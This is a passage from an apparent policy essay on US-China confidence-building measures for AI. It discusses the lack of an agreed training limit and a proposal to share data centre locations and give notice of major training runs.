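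Neither arrangement can settle doubts about compliance with a training limit, because the two countries have not agreed on one. The consultative commission of 1972 could compare a strange radar or silo with the text of a treaty. If an American official asked today about a large new building in China, China could decline to answer without breaking any promise.

The channel could still prepare for such questions. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence in which secure contacts between senior officials come well before any limit on training. In the same stage, the two countries would tell each other in confidence the location and size of their data centres, and would give notice of major training runs. This would leave fewer sites for either side to discover by satellite and wonder about.
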